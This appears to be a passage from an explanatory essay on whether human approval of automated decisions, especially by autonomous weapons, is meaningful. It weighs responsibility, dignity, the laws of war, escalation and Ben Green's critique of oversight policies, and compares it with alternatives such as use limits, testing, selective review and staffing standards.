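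A government could accept that review lowers performance and still require it so that someone is responsible for each death. But it is fair to blame a reviewer only if they had a real chance to decide differently. An officer with a few seconds and a misleading display has almost none. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame and protect the system, as a car's crumple zone takes the impact and protects the driver.

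A reviewer who has control in name only can weaken responsibility by drawing attention away from the people who designed, bought and deployed the system. Roff and Moyes argue that accountability must also reach the organisations that produce such systems. The Senate committee's draft would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". A commander who decides to deploy a weapon could bear that responsibility even if no one reviews each shot.

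Other people object that it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. In the NOTUS report, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand says, "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." On this view, a machine violates people's dignity if it kills them when no one has considered whether they should die. A reviewer who approves a strike without thinking about the target does not solve this problem.

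Critics of the dignity argument can reply that artillery crews do not consider their individual victims either, and that people in a war zone might prefer whichever weapon is least likely to kill them by mistake. Evidence about accuracy cannot settle this dispute, because it is about whether the wrong lies in how someone decides to kill or only in the resulting deaths. The dignity argument applies much more to weapons that target people than to those that intercept missiles. The ICRC reflected this distinction in 2021 when it proposed banning autonomous weapons aimed at people but only restricting many of those aimed at objects.

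The laws of war give another reason for human judgment. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Human Rights Watch considers human judgment essential for following these laws. Someone who approves an attack without knowing who is nearby or what the attack would achieve has not made the necessary judgment.

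But the law doesn't obviously require a person to make that judgment at the moment of firing. A commander can make it beforehand if the situation is unlikely to change. If a weapon waits six hours and a market opens next to the target, the earlier judgment is out of date. A short limit on the time between judgment and firing can therefore do more to keep an attack lawful than a hurried approval just before the weapon fires.

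Human approval might also keep a conflict from escalating. Suppose two countries have weapons that respond to each other automatically every ten seconds. A false alarm could lead to 30 attacks in five minutes, before political leaders knew about it. If leaders on one side took five minutes to approve each response, they would have time to ask what had happened.

In this case, the delay caused by human review is a benefit, unless waiting would leave a country unable to defend itself. A careless reviewer would also add some delay, but so could a timer. Ending the exchange requires someone who can recognise the false alarm and is free to refuse.

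### Green's case against oversight rules

Human review in name only can also make a bad system look safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasise that officials can overrule the algorithm, and others require meaningful human involvement.

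Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies still reassure the public, because an agency can point to the person who makes the final decision. This helps agencies justify flawed algorithms that they might otherwise have to fix or abandon. It also lets agencies and software companies shift the blame for bad decisions to front-line staff.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the machine. But awareness may not be enough to prevent it. The students in Skitka's study knew that their aid was imperfect and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

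Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed kind of human oversight. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after a democratic review had approved this justification. For example, a benefits office that planned to have staff check every refusal might first have to run a trial with known errors and publish how many errors the staff caught and how many correct decisions they overturned.

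Human oversight sometimes works, as it did with the faulty risk scores in Allegheny County, which is a good reason not to dismiss it altogether. This does not undermine Green's proposal, because the county could have presented such evidence in favour of oversight.

A more serious objection is that demanding proof could keep a worse method in use. Officials who work without an algorithm also make mistakes, and nobody asks them to prove their accuracy first. If an algorithm with imperfect oversight would prevent 100 wrongful refusals of benefits a year, a two-year review would leave 200 people without money they should have received. An agency could reduce this harm by starting with a small trial and judging the old and new methods by the same standard.

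It is also hard to prove that human review works when errors are rare. Even if reviewers caught all 30 planted errors in a trial, their true catch rate could still be as low as about 90 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than real ones. Requiring evidence can therefore expose reviewers who perform badly, but it cannot guarantee that human review will stop a disaster.

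Public review would be especially difficult for weapons, because armies keep many details secret. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the senior review. Independent inspectors with security clearance could examine the evidence without publishing it, though the public would have to trust the inspectors.

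### Alternatives to case-by-case approval

People can control a machine in other ways than by approving its actions one at a time.

| Alternative | When people exercise control | What it may fail to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on place, time and targets | Mainly before use | Mistakes within the limits |
| Testing | Before use | Failures in conditions that the tests left out |
| Selective review | During use, for some actions | Errors in actions that nobody reviews |
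| Staffing standards | During use | Errors that even attentive reviewers cannot recognise |

Limits on a weapon's use reduce harm without relying on anyone's attention in the final seconds before an attack. The US directive already requires that a weapon finish an attack within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop the attack or ask an operator for more input. In 2021, the ICRC also recommended limits on the kinds of targets and on the duration, area and scale of an attack.

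A time limit on automatic fire can greatly reduce mistakes. In the earlier Patriot example, a computer that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would make about four such mistakes in 30 days. If commanders allowed automatic fire only during missile warnings totaling six hours, and flights were spread evenly, the expected number of mistakes during automatic fire would fall to about 0.03. This works only if the warnings are reliable, because a missile that arrives without one may get through.

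Limits also don't help when the wrong target is inside them. The airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down was flying near a battle, so limiting only the area of engagement would not have protected it. A ban on engaging aircraft in civilian air corridors might have, but it would also give an enemy a safe route of attack.

Testing can reveal faults before anyone dies, but it requires many trials when failures are rare. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. To show with that confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 10,000 decisions, they would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake. Testers can run that many in simulation, but the results only apply to real use if the simulation resembles the battlefield.

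Testing also helps only if someone acts on the results, and the Army failed to act on some of the Patriot's known faults. The US directive now requires new tests when a weapon's software changes, and monitoring for changes in its surroundings that make further tests necessary. It also requires developers to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly when it behaves in unintended ways.

Selective review has worked well in breast cancer screening, where radiologists gave more attention to high-risk examinations. A weapon could similarly require human approval only when its confidence in identifying a target was low. But an enemy who disguises one object as another may cause the machine to misidentify it with high confidence, so confidence is a poor guide to which decisions need review. Commanders could instead require approval for any target near a hospital, a civilian flight path or their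 own troops. This rule would still work when the machine misidentified the target, provided it had the location right.

Where a person must approve each action, staffing standards can make the approval more than a formality. A rule could set a minimum time per decision, a maximum number of machines per operator, and regular breaks. The US directive requires training and clear displays but sets none of these numbers. If each proposed target needed ten minutes of review, an analyst who reviewed for six hours a day could handle 36 targets. An army that wanted to attack 1,000 targets a day would need 28 analysts. Without a minimum time, it could meet a duty to approve every target with far fewer analysts by having them approve faster.

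These standards are least practical in a sudden attack, when a ship cannot add operators or spend ten minutes on each missile. Limits and prior testing are more suitable there, along with a veto where there is time to use it. Planned strikes usually leave time for a person to examine the target, and adequate staffing makes this more likely to happen. Staffing standards are also relatively easy to inspect, since an auditor can compare the number of decisions with the hours people worked. The auditor would still have to test those people with targets they should reject to find out whether they catch mistakes.
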